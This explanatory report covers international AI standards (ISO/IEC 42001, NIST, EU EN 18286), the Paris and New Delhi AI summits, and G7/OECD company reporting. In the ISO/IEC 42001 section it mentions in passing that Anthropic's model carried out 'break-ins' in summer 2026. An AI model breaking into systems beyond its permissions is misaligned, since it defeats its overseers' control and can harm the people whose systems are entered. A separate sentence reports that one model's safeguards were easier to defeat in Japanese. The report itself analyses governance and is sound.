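Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act specifies no figure or test. Legislators left such details to technical standards, as they do for toys and medical devices. Standards committees were already writing AI standards for companies worldwide. In December 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard under which an organisation can have its management of AI certified.

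### From draft to obligation

An ISO or IEC standard starts when a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN, proposes a project and enough others agree to take part. These bodies nominate experts, many of them company employees, to a working group that writes the draft. National bodies comment on it, the group revises it, and each national body then casts one vote. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Company staff have no vote, although they may help decide how their national body votes. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, follow similar steps but give larger countries' votes more weight.

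Standards are voluntary when published, but customers and governments can give companies strong reasons to follow them. A large customer can require a standard in a contract. Private certification companies can audit a supplier against it, and national accreditation bodies check those companies. ISO itself does not certify anyone. Legislators can reward a standard's use, as Texas did in 2025 with an AI law that can give companies a defence if they substantially follow a recognised framework. Members of the World Trade Organization have also agreed to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate, so a standard can shape the law of a country that had little part in writing it.

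### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and what auditors check

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work but doesn't specify how well its AI systems must perform. The organisation first decides which activities and AI systems to include. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, decide how to deal with them, and separately assess how each system could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must also train people, keep records, audit itself, review the results and correct any problems.

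An annex lists 38 controls, such as those on data quality, documentation, information for users and ways for staff to report concerns. An organisation can leave out a control if it explains why in a statement of applicability.

Auditors certify an organisation in two stages. They first read its documents to see whether it is ready, then interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the procedures. Shorter audits follow every year, and the organisation must renew its certificate after three years.

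The auditors do not normally test the AI model. The certificate covers only the activities the organisation chose to include, and the organisation sets most of its own criteria for acceptable risk. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The certificate did not cover how its model would behave, so the model's break-ins in summer 2026 do not mean the auditors made a mistake.

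### Related standards and the American framework

Three other ISO/IEC documents support the main standard, ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general method of risk management to AI. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to assess an AI system's effects on people and society. Both contain only guidance, so nobody can be certified against them. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification companies, such as what auditors must know about AI. Companies had already obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by then, because that standard was published 19 months earlier.

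NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and free, whereas ISO sells its standards. The framework has four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, and "map" means working out where a system will operate and whom it could harm. Organisations then "measure" those risks and "manage" them, starting with the most serious. A profile for generative AI followed in July 2024, listing 12 risks and more than 200 suggested actions. The risks include confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false, and help with chemical and biological weapons.

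A government can revise its own framework more easily than dozens of national bodies can revise an ISO standard. In July 2025, for example, the Trump administration called in its AI Action Plan for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

### Why the EU needed its own standard

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the two organisations for harmonised standards, which carry more legal weight than ISO's. The Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The committee writes a draft, the public can comment, and national bodies vote. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the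 legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament or a member state can still object.

Article 17 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for this but decided it was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective were fundamentally different from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, an effect that can be positive. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO's definition, a company could treat a biased product mainly as a threat to its reputation, whereas the Act's definition focuses on the people the product harms.

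Existing standards also have practical gaps. Slides from BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, compare them with Article 17, which requires a developer to have a strategy for complying with the Act, including how it will show that each system conforms. BSI found nothing on this in ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management.

The European standards were due in April 2025, and their lateness helped delay the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission had requested them a year before legislators adopted the Act, so the committee began work while the law was still changing. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission replaced its request later that year. It could have written its own "common specifications",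 but it preferred to support the committee and consider guidance to fill the gaps. CEN and CENELEC later allowed committees to publish a draft directly after a successful first vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written when the draft reached public enquiry, describes it as a "home-grown" European text. National bodies finished voting on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, a European consumer organisation, with contributing from the beginning. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates formal adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited the standard in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14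 October.

Developers can therefore prepare that part of their compliance more than a year before the duties for uses such as recruitment take effect. Requirements for the AI system itself, including its accuracy, need separate standards.

### A firm that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small firm sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for employers. EU law will treat the software as high-risk. In a test, it shortlists 30% of men but only 18% of equally qualified women, which is 0.6 times the men's rate.

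| Document | What the firm does if it follows it |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Lists how the ranking could go wrong, for instance because the software learned from past hires who were mostly men. Judges how likely and how serious each problem is, and chooses a response. |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Records whom the software affects, including applicants who never hear of it. Considers misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. |
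| ISO/IEC 42001 | Makes someone responsible, sets objectives (including one for fairness), checks the results against them, keeps records and corrects failures. |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing itself. Its certifier must send auditors who know enough about AI to ask about the result of 0.6. |
| NIST framework | Covers similar ground through the four functions, without a certificate. |
| NIST generative-AI profile | Checks for invented qualifications, if the software also writes summaries of CVs. |
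| EN 18286 | Plans how to comply with the AI Act, including how to monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents to regulators. |

The firm still has to decide whether 0.6 is acceptable. A rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978 would treat any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum ratio, so if the firm chose a limit of 0.5, an auditor could question its reasoning, especially if the limit conflicted with discrimination law, but could not say the firm had missed a figure in the standard.

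None of these documents binds the firm by itself. An employer might insist on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before buying the software. EN 18286 gives the firm a legal advantage in the EU, though the firm can show that it meets Article 17 in another way. An applicant can't use either document to demand a review of her ranking, and depends on the employer and the law for that.

### Coordination among the standards bodies

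A firm that sells in several countries would prefer not to prove the same thing in each one. ISO and IEC have agreements with CEN and CENELEC that let them develop standards together, and JTC 21 is using this arrangement for a standard on AI system logs. The third global body is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments.

On 2 and 3 December 2025 the three global bodies held the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul. In a joint statement they promised to build social as well as technical considerations into standards, study how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of participants, and help countries develop expertise. These promises concern how committees work and set no requirements for AI systems. Wider participation takes money and trained people, which many governments and civil society groups lack. Brookings' *Network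 architecture for global AI policy* (2025) had called for broader access to standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries.

ITU is also working on testing. Its technical Study Group 21 studies benchmarking, and a workshop at a summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026 built on that work, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. At the same summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. China is outside the government institutes' testing network, so ITU gives Chinese and Western experts somewhere else to discuss how to measure a model, though separate efforts could produce two sets of methods.

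### The companies' offer to the G7

The documents from ISO and JTC 21 set no capability thresholds for frontier models. On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined G7 leaders at a working lunch in Évian, France, and proposed new bodies that would focus on these models.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a technical standards body led by the United States and supported by the leading companies. It could update its standards every quarter, according to *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years, so the faster pace is attractive. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international body with "globally accepted standards for testing". Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a US-led coalition of democracies that would also control access to AI and isolate adversaries such as China. China votes on ISO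 standards, so Amodei's coalition would be much narrower than the existing system.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed that the United States could lead a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, urges the leaders to accept the offer but to include governments and civil society in writing the standards and make compliance compulsory. He calls the offer self-serving, because companies want to avoid differing national rules, but sees an opportunity in it. He would also extend the standards beyond technical questions to how companies behave, including whether they give smaller developers fair access to computing power.

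Wheeler takes his models from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. National bank regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. His examples support the case for enforcement, but they also show how much the offer lacked, since bank regulators have legal powers while the US federal government relies on frontier developers to volunteer.

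Hassabis set out a fuller plan in July, modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American brokers. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), the proposed body would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

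*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) describes a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. It also reports that the organisers had not agreed on whether the authority should test models itself, who could join, or how to divide the work with CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would keep out competitors, especially developers of open models.

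American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it, which weakens the comparison with a body that has no government oversight. Such a body would depend on the consent of the companies it was meant to restrain, much as the Seoul commitments do.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has raised a similar concern about company influence on the European committee, JTC 21. It looked at 143 of the committee's members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% academia and 9% civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The group complained to the Ombudsman that the committee was "dominated by a few large companies".

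In its reply, the Commission cited a questionnaire that the committee had started in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be correct if some consultants called themselves independent. The Commission holds no official statistics, and outsiders cannot check because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

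The Commission also argues that companies will be the main users of the standards and have much of the necessary technical knowledge. Those are good reasons to include companies, but they do not justify hiding whom the experts work for. Other groups have some influence. An association of small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives the Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, and ANEC €1.37 million. Neither organisation has a vote on the final text, and the Commission concedes that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

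Brookings (2024) warned that government engagement can undermine the research-driven, bottom-up process that makes international standards useful, so giving governments a larger role would not necessarily help. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be a smaller step. The Commission refuses access to working documents because, it says, disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It accepts that harmonised standards become part of EU law once cited and that the public then has a right to see them, but by then the committee has already made its choices. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

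### Whether a process can make AI safe

The other common objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that a firm can follow every procedure in it and still sell a harmful product. Two certified suppliers could sell recruitment software with very different error rates, and an employer could not tell this from their certificates.

Supporters of process standards can reply that no single figure would suit both a CV ranker and a surgical robot. A process also produces evidence. If the recruitment firm records the result of 0.6 and does nothing, a regulator or court can examine that record. This helps only where somebody has the power to demand the records and a rule to judge them by.

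The Commission expects more precision from harmonised standards. In its checklist, it asks for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. Standards that met those criteria would answer much of the objection about process but make it matter more who sits on the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says the committee has to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. How much worse a hiring tool may treat women than men, for example, is a political question. Legislators could set that limit and leave the committee to work out how to measure the difference in treatment.

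## The Paris and New Delhi summits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers hoped to have proposals for common risk thresholds ready for the next AI summit. The joint statement from that next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, contained no thresholds. The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 does not use the word "safety". The summits also grew from a closed meeting of about 150 people into a public event with hundreds of thousands of visitors, and their main subject became how more countries could share in the benefits of AI.

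### What 58 countries agreed in Paris

France's AI Action Summit had five themes: public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance, and innovation (Partnership on AI, *The AI Action Summit*). Frontier risk, the main subject at Bletchley Park, came under one of the five.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final statement with its list of signatories: 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India and Brazil signed, as did seven African countries. They agreed on six priorities:

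- making AI accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for workers and labour markets
- making AI environmentally sustainable
- coordinating international governance better

Like the Bletchley Declaration, the Paris statement creates no enforceable duties for companies or governments. Its signatories promised to "continue the work on AI transparency" but did not specify who should disclose what. They also repeated an earlier promise to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel at the United Nations.

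The more tangible results were new organisations. Founding members launched Current AI, a foundation to support AI in the public interest. Its tasks under the statement include helping with open data, models, audits, computing power and training for countries and projects that lack them. France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union started a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on AI and jobs.

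These bodies collect information or pay for projects. They could help a country that cannot afford its own research on how AI affects workers, but none of them tests frontier models or checks what developers do.

### Two refusals and an overdue check

The United States and Britain did not sign. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, gives their reasons. Britain said the text was unclear about global governance and did too little to address AI's effects on national security. Vice President JD Vance set out the American position in a speech at the summit. He wanted governments to talk more about AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

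Britain wanted more on one kind of risk, while the United States wanted less emphasis on risk and regulation, so France could hardly have satisfied both with the same changes.

Companies had also promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Before the summit, GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* described the safety work from Bletchley and Seoul as still "a core component", within the theme of trust. Critics complained that the summit gave the companies' commitments little attention, and its statement supports that criticism. In one sentence, governments commended the two earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement does not list which companies had published a framework or mention frontier models.

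Governments missed an opportunity at the Paris summit to ask each company what it had done to meet the Seoul pledge. The summit fell on the pledge's deadline, and no official body was checking whether companies had kept it. Outside groups such as METR and the Midas Project tracked compliance instead.

Singh and colleagues count references to AI safety in each summit's main text and find 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six at Paris and none at New Delhi. The six at Paris include two uses of the word "safe". The exact phrase "AI safety" appears only twice in the Paris text, once in the name of the Bletchley summit.

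### The New Delhi Declaration

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, over five days in February 2026. It was the first in the series to be held in the Global South. India focused on how countries could use existing AI in fields such as farming, health care and education, while earlier hosts had mostly focused on how companies should build powerful models safely.

The text that leaders agreed on 19 February (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven pillars, which the summit called "chakras". Each pillar mentions something that a working group had produced.

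| Pillar | What the endorsing governments say | What it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | All countries need affordable access to what AI requires | A charter on spreading access |
| Economic growth and social good | Widespread use of AI can drive development | The Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing successful uses |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trust depends on secure and robust AI | The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice |
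| Science | More countries need research infrastructure | A network of scientific institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging experience |
| Human capital | Workers, officials and the public need AI skills | Principles for retraining and a workforce playbook |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI should use less energy | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |

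The governments "take note" of most of these documents, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without adopting or accepting them. Only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to Singh and colleagues. The declaration also describes nearly all the documents as voluntary, and its conclusion refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

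In the trust pillar, which is two short paragraphs long, governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" while promoting the public interest. They say that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important but do not define security. The pillar does not ask anyone to test a model, publish a result or report an incident. The whole declaration never uses the words risk, transparency, privacy or governance, and does not mention human rights. It also contains nothing about reasons, human review or complaints for people affected by an AI system's decision, such as a refused loan.

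Singh and colleagues describe an earlier version of the plan that went slightly further. In it, a working group they call "Safe and Trusted AI" proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing and deploying AI in the Global South. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that the Commons was renamed. The new name is apparently the Trusted AI Commons, which drops the word "safety", the original purpose of the summit series.

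Governments had settled the wording of the New Delhi declaration before the summit began, so the public sessions could hardly have influenced it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to member states on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text.

The voluntary principles may have little effect, as the pillar on efficiency shows. At the summit, companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment, including pledges of about $100 billion each from the Indian groups Reliance and Adani, much of it for data centres. According to one essay in the Carnegie India collection, India's data centre capacity is expected to grow from 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, and the centres' share of national electricity use to rise from under 1% to about 3%. Most of the centres are in cities that are already short of water. India signed the principles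 on resource-conscious AI but, according to the essay, has no national policy on building and running data centres and no binding sustainability requirements for them.

### Who endorsed it, and why they could

News reports give different totals for endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration because countries kept joining. On 21 February India announced 88 endorsers, 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The ministry's current list has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Carnegie India's figure of 92 countries plus the EU and the fund counts those two organisations twice.

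The New Delhi list includes the United States, China and Russia, as well as pairs of adversaries such as Israel and Iran. It has twelve African countries, five more than signed in Paris, but Nigeria and South Africa, two of the continent's largest economies, signed in Paris and are not on the New Delhi list.

The United States still opposed international rules on AI. Singh and colleagues report that its statement in New Delhi strongly opposed any mechanism for governing AI globally. It could endorse the declaration anyway, probably because the text proposes no such mechanism and promises to respect national sovereignty.

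Britain's signature on the New Delhi text is harder to explain. Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement because it found it unclear on global governance and weak on national security, and the New Delhi text mentions neither subject. Either Britain had lowered its standard within a year, or it had other reasons for refusing in Paris that it did not give.

The joint American and Chinese endorsement does not show that the two countries were cooperating. China had only a limited presence at the summit, DGA Group noted, while the American delegation was more visible. On 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains.

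### What the companies promised

On 19 February, AI companies made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket from India.

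In the first commitment, companies promise to study how people use their systems and to publish the results in anonymous, combined form by the next summit. India's IT ministry wanted evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. In the second, companies promise better tests of how AI systems perform in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests neglect. At the launch, the Indian minister introduced "two significant commitments" but then listed four, the last two of which mostly repeat the second, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026).

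Neither commitment concerns dangerous capabilities or what a company should do about them, so the heading "a pair of safety commitments" in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) overstates what they cover.

Testing in more languages can still make people safer, since the government institutes' joint tests had found one model's safeguards much easier to defeat in Japanese than in English. But a company could probably claim to have kept its promise by testing whether its chatbot is useful in Telugu, without testing whether its safeguards hold.

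Civil society groups had campaigned for such testing for years. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment "a massive step forward" but find the available tests weak. Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Developers often translate questions from English, which can miss what local users need to know. Tuberculosis, for example, is much more common in India than in most Western countries, so a translated health test may contain few of the questions an Indian patient would ask. Bhatia and colleagues want three things that the New Delhi commitment does not require: tests designed with the help of local experts and speakers, evaluators independent of the companies, and regular publication of detailed results.

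There is little evidence so far that companies have acted, and most of it predates the promise. Shortly before the signing, Anthropic announced that it was building tests of Indian-language performance in areas such as agriculture and law, with help from Indian nonprofits. It had started improving its training data in ten Indian languages six months earlier. Two days before the signing, Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) set out a programme for the Global South that included stronger multilingual AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) again lists investment in languages that are poorly represented in training data.

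This work fits the second commitment, but the companies might well have done it anyway. The first is easier to check because it requires a publication by the Geneva summit in June 2027. The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, so India has not created a new body to check on them. Each company will choose which figures to combine and publish, and has an interest in choosing flattering ones.

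### Four summits compared

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Frontier risk | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public interest, work, trust, governance and innovation | Using AI for development |
| Attendance | About 150 | Lower than at Bletchley | Over 1,000 | About 600,000 |
| Endorsers of the main text | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
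| References to safety | 15 | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The attendance figures for Bletchley and New Delhi are not comparable. Bletchley was an invitation-only discussion, while the New Delhi summit was open to the public and included a trade fair with more than 300 exhibitors, so most of its 600,000 recorded visitors took no part in the negotiations. According to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), attendees found it far more accessible than earlier summits but saw fewer of the top government and business leaders who make policy. At least 20 heads of state and government still attended.

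The number of endorsers is a better measure of reach, though a government gives up more by endorsing some texts than others. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only eleven endorsers, but they promised to build a network of testing institutes, and the network still exists.

### Did breadth help?

Singh and colleagues argue for the wider agenda. Most countries will use AI systems built by foreign companies, and their governments have practical questions that the first summits hardly touched, such as how to get computing power and whether a model works in local languages. In their view, India showed that a developing country could set the terms of a major negotiation on technology and win broad support for them. They expect later hosts to find it hard to return to a narrower agenda.

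Carnegie India's scholars give the Global AI Impact Commons as an example of what this can achieve. It describes AI projects in a standard format, including the money and staff each one required, so that another government can judge whether to copy them. One entry covers Adalat AI, software used in Indian courtrooms. African countries that share India's common-law tradition are now piloting it. Carnegie India helped build the Commons, so its praise is not independent, but its scholars also note that the collection records only successes, and they suggest adding projects that failed or harmed users. An official deciding whether to buy such a system would learn at least as much from those projects.

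The complaint that extra topics dilute the series predates the Paris summit. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reported it in 2024 and found that it had "some merit", because its focus on safety had set the first summit apart from many other diplomatic meetings on AI. CSIS still thought Seoul had produced substantive results. It is harder to say that New Delhi did so on frontier safety, because it asked less of developers than Seoul had, even though their models were much more capable by then.

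In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue that the summits' wider agenda did not turn to the everyday harms that critics of Bletchley had wanted them to address. Doing so might have justified the move away from catastrophic risk. They see New Delhi as continuing the shift in Paris away from both governance and safety towards innovation and the promotion of national AI companies.

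They report that the summit's dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, welcomed people being able to attend without an invitation, but said that organisers had excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies were there. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. People who work on AI ethics and those who work on AI safety had both started to rely on side events.

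The New Delhi declaration supports Alanoca and Okolo's main point, although they are writing as advocates and a badly placed panel does not prove that anyone ignored its ideas. The Bletchley text describes fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight as important, and the Paris statement refers to human rights, but the New Delhi declaration mentions none of these. The summits reached far more governments, which gave the series a stronger claim to represent the world, but the declaration offered less to people harmed by AI systems than the earlier texts had.

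### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second returns safety to the official agenda, though as part of a broad phrase about use. Before the summit, companies, researchers and civil society will be able to join consultations through a series of events called Road to Geneva.

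Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, said in July 2026 that participation by developing countries would be one of the main issues, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He also wanted closer links between rules, science and practical uses. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence its agenda or political results. Alanoca and Okolo also ask for a role for civil society in designing the agenda, dates that suit people from different regions, and help with visas and costs in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities.

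The Swiss government chose Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, to shape the summit. Her appointment fits a suggestion in the Carnegie India collection that Switzerland start talks on a CERN-like institution that would audit AI models for everyone. Developing countries and small companies could then get independent tests that they cannot afford now. Switzerland has not adopted the idea as a goal for the summit.

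### Proposals for a permanent structure

Each host has been able to change the summit's subject because the series has no charter or permanent staff. A week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) urged governments in an Oxford University memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, to replace this "improvised sequence" with a more formal structure. The memo covers five things organisers have to settle: who hosts, who provides the secretariat, who takes part, who sets the agenda and how often the summits happen.

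An update in July 2026 found limited progress. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, note that hosts are now known up to 2028, which lets organisers plan further ahead. But hosts still set the agenda, and the secretariat is still ad hoc. The update recommends four changes:

- two tracks of participation
- a more durable secretariat
- joint work on the agenda
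- separate technical meetings, so that a growing public event does not displace work on frontier models

Nobody officially asked in Paris about what governments and companies had previously promised. A secretariat could have kept a list of those promises and followed up on them at the next summit. Technical meetings would also address part of the dispute over how broad the summits should be, because a host could devote the main event to development without ending the discussion of testing and thresholds. The government testing institutes already work this way, and their network has kept meeting whatever the summit's theme.

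The plan also has weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, helped write both documents, and the people most concerned about frontier risk would gain most from a protected track for it. If only countries with advanced AI industries or testing institutes could join the technical meetings, the others would be left with speeches and exhibitions, and the old complaint about exclusivity would return. The United States may also object to anything that looks like a permanent institution for governing AI.

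Governments could test the idea cheaply by holding a technical meeting alongside the Geneva summit and publishing a list of earlier promises and their outcomes. The Swiss government's August 2026 decision covers only one summit and does not mention a permanent secretariat.

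## Company reports and incident reporting at the G7 and OECD

The G7, unlike the AI summits, could ask an existing organisation, the OECD, to follow up on its requests to companies. Since 2025 the OECD has published reports in which companies describe how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. It also tracks harm involving AI systems and has designed a common form for reporting it. Companies face no penalty if they don't follow the code, report on how they apply it or use the form.

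### How the Hiroshima code became a questionnaire

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the G7's digital ministers took up their leaders' promise to monitor the code. The OECD then designed a reporting form at the G7's request. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a draft that year, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished version on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

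Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, examined how the form works in practice ("HAIP" is short for Hiroshima AI Process). It had 39 questions in seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and tests for risks
- how it manages risks and protects its systems
- what it publishes about its systems
- who is responsible, and how it handles incidents
- how it tells people that content comes from AI
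- what safety research it does or pays for
- how it tries to benefit society

The OECD defines advanced AI so broadly that both the developer of a loan-scoring system and a bank that uses it could fill in the form. But to be eligible, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. This excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, as well as organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

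The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full and names the organisation. It warns that taking part does not mean an organisation complies with any other framework. Organisations can submit their answers without an independent audit.

### Who reported in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. The list in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Amazon, IBM, Meta, Mistral AI and xAI are not on it.

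Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part. All of them except Amazon submitted a report, but according to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the form submitted one.

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. None came from France, Italy or the UK, all G7 members. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by a civil society group that supports the process, counted 25 by 4 May 2026, so participation had almost stopped growing.

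### What the companies wrote

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses reports from 20 organisations (the OECD's website now gives the number as 25). Its findings describe what the organisations wrote about themselves.

When assessing risk, large technology companies tended to look at harm to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller organisations focused on risks in their own sector. Many used red-teaming, and some used AI tools to test other AI systems. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds, according to *G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the analysis.

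Outside testing was less common. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, which covers the first 19 reports, found that only some organisations relied on third-party audits or expert panels to check their risk management.

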